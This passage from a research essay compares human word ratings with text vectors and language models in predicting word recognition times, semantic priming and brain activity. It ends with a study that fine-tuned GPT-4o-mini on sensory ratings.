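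A rough calculation shows how much the ratings should add to a text-based estimate. Suppose the estimate correlates with the valence ratings at *r* and predicts response times only through what it shares with them. If the ratings explain 2% of the variance in response times, the estimate should explain 2% × *r*². Early text vectors reached an *r* of roughly 0.7, so they would explain about 1% and the ratings would add another 1%. GPT-4's estimates correlate with the ratings at 0.88, so they would explain about 1.5% and the ratings would add less than 0.5%. With more than 12,000 words, even an addition that small would be statistically significant, but it could come entirely from errors in the estimate.

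The choice of text measure can reverse a result. Kuperman and colleagues found that people recognise calm words faster than exciting ones, but an earlier study had found the opposite. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's word frequency counts, which came from school and college texts. Exciting words are rarer in textbooks than in films or online discussions, so those counts underestimated how familiar the words were. In the statistical model, faster recognition due to familiarity then appeared to be an effect of arousal.

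Researchers also disagree about whether unpleasant words slow recognition. Several studies found that people recognise both pleasant and unpleasant words faster than neutral ones. Kuperman and colleagues found the same pattern until they allowed the effect of valence to depend on a word's frequency. They argue that the earlier studies used too many extremely unpleasant words, which are unusually common in text. Such words made up 4.8% of the ANEW list, which those studies relied on, but only 0.7% of Warriner and colleagues' list.

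### Are abstract words more emotional to the reader?

The same dispute affects the theory that emotion matters most for abstract words. Kousta and colleagues compared 40 abstract words with 40 concrete ones, matched on 12 properties, including frequency, familiarity and how easily people can picture them. People recognised the abstract words in 568 milliseconds on average and the concrete ones in 590.

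The researchers suspected that the abstract words had an advantage because they were more emotional. In a second experiment, they used 774 words with nearly neutral valence, and the advantage disappeared. In a third, they used 480 words from the whole range of valence, and concreteness no longer had a statistically significant effect once they controlled for valence and arousal.

These results fit the explanation, but a missing effect is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of emotional and neutral words. *Differential emotional processing in concrete and abstract words* made that comparison with 127 people and 45 words of each kind. People recognised pleasant and unpleasant words faster than neutral ones, but the advantage was larger for concrete than abstract words.

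That contradicts the idea that emotion helps people more when a word is abstract. Abstract words may still be emotional more often, which could be enough to make responses to them slightly faster on average. These experiments controlled for frequency and similar properties, so they have the same limitation as Kuperman and colleagues' study.

### How one word affects the next

People recognise a word faster if they have just seen one with a related meaning, such as *rat* before *mouse*. This effect, called semantic priming, lets researchers measure how closely two words are related without asking anyone to judge them. Researchers can also use it to compare ratings directly with text vectors.

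*The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* (Fernandino and Conant, 2023) tested 31 people on 210 nouns. Each noun appeared in two sessions about a week apart, preceded by a different word each time. The preceding word was on the screen for 150 milliseconds, and participants were told to ignore it and decide whether what followed was a real word. The difference in response time between the sessions showed which preceding word had helped more.

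The researchers then checked whether the more helpful word was also the more similar one according to ten models. Two used human ratings, including one based on 48 of Binder and colleagues' properties, which cover the senses, movement and emotion. Five used text vectors (word2vec, GloVe, fastText, latent semantic analysis and an older method based on counts), and three used categories such as animals and tools. Because the models' predictions often overlap, the researchers used partial correlation, which measures how well one model predicts priming after removing what it shares with another.

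Similarity in the human ratings predicted priming independently of the other models, but there was no evidence that text vectors or categories did. Unlike any of the text models, the ratings even predicted priming beyond people's own judgements of how similar the words were.

The researchers picked the earlier words partly by their similarity in text and made sure that this similarity varied widely, so a lack of variation can't explain the text models' failure. But they also left out word pairs that people strongly associate, and text might have predicted priming best for those pairs. The study also relied on plain cosines, a weakness it shares with De Deyne and colleagues' comparison.

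### Which words produce similar brain activity

Fernandino and colleagues made a similar comparison with brain scans in an earlier study, published in 2022. Fernandino Lab's *The stuff of thought is the stuff of experience* describes the method. People read words in a scanner, 524 in total across two experiments, ranging from animals and tools to social events and abstract ideas. The researchers recorded activity at each point in the brain for each word, then used representational similarity analysis to check whether words with similar ratings or similar text vectors also produced similar patterns of activity.

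According to Fernandino and Conant, the 48 ratings explained all the variance that word2vec or GloVe did, plus another 17% of the predictable variance. The study's scans of single words are easier to analyse than the whole-sentence recordings that had predicted the psychNorms norms poorly.

A second brain study, *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories*, gave a more mixed result. Researchers scanned people reading words for actions and objects. Text vectors matched activity patterns in some regions towards the front of the left side of the brain and at the front of the temporal lobe. Models that included experiential information matched the patterns in other regions, including one involved in controlling movement. Both kinds of model matched activity in some regions for action words, but only the models with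 experiential information did so for object words.

If text vectors match activity in regions where ratings do not, the ratings lack some relevant information that the text vectors contain. The two studies may disagree partly because a single score for a large part of the brain can hide differences between regions. They also used different words, and the second covered no category as abstract as *justice*.

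Neither result isolates affect, because the experiential models combine emotion with vision, touch and movement. A 2017 study by Wang and colleagues, which De Deyne and colleagues describe, addresses affect more directly. People in a scanner judged how familiar words were. Across abstract words, the main pattern of brain activity correlated with experiential ratings but not with text vectors, and it correlated more strongly with valence than with social interaction. This is some of the best evidence that affect explains brain activity text measures do not, although it concerns only one pattern of activity and the text vectors of the time.

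Word2vec and GloVe are also weak baselines by current standards. Language models represent valence more accurately, particularly when they process a word in context, so their activations might account for part of the 17% that ratings added in the 2022 study. A demanding test would train probes to predict ratings of the 48 properties from a language model's activations, replace the human ratings with these predictions, and measure how much of the gain remained.

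### Training a model on the ratings

If ratings contain information that a language model lacks or fails to use, training the model on them should also improve it at other tasks. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the Lancaster sensory and bodily ratings of 2,358 English words, then asked it to rate 1,572 other words.

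The researchers measured whether the model gave similar ratings to words that people rated similarly. The correlation rose from 0.19 before fine-tuning to 0.72 afterwards. After fine-tuning, the model's ratings also correlated with people's at more than 0.8 for seven of the 11 properties.

The improvement carried over to another language. Training on Dutch ratings gave a correlation of 0.58 for English words, and training on English ratings raised the correlation for Dutch words from 0.13 to 0.64. The improvement also partly carried over to bodily action. Training on the Dutch ratings, which covered only the six senses, raised the correlation for bodily action in English from 0.11 to 0.35.

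The training carried over poorly between tasks. The researchers trained another version on 800 multiple-choice questions about what things look, sound, feel, taste or smell like. That version rated words no better than the original model on five of the 11 properties. For touch, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.53, while the version trained on English ratings reached 0.83.

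Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on ratings reorganises the model's representations, partly because the fine-tuned model was most accurate on different words than the original model. But the researchers analysed only the models' numerical answers, not their activations, so the training may have changed how the model answers more than what it represents.

That is a real possibility, because the original model's ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. It probably misinterpreted the question, like the small Gemma and Llama models with negative sensory scores. The poor transfer from multiple-choice questions also fits this, since those questions would not teach the model how people use a scale from 0 to 5.

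All these tests still use ratings as the outcome. To show that training on affective or moral ratings has broader benefits, researchers would have to test the model on tasks that don't involve such ratings, such as listing the properties of abstract words or predicting how quickly people recognise a word. The 2026 study by De Deyne, Huang and colleagues provides a precedent, since a model they fine-tuned on free associations also became better at predicting recognition times. A useful control would be to fine-tune a second model on an equal number of ratings for a property such as word length. If both models improved equally on the other tasks, the cause would be training on human data in general, not the affective or moral content of the ratings.
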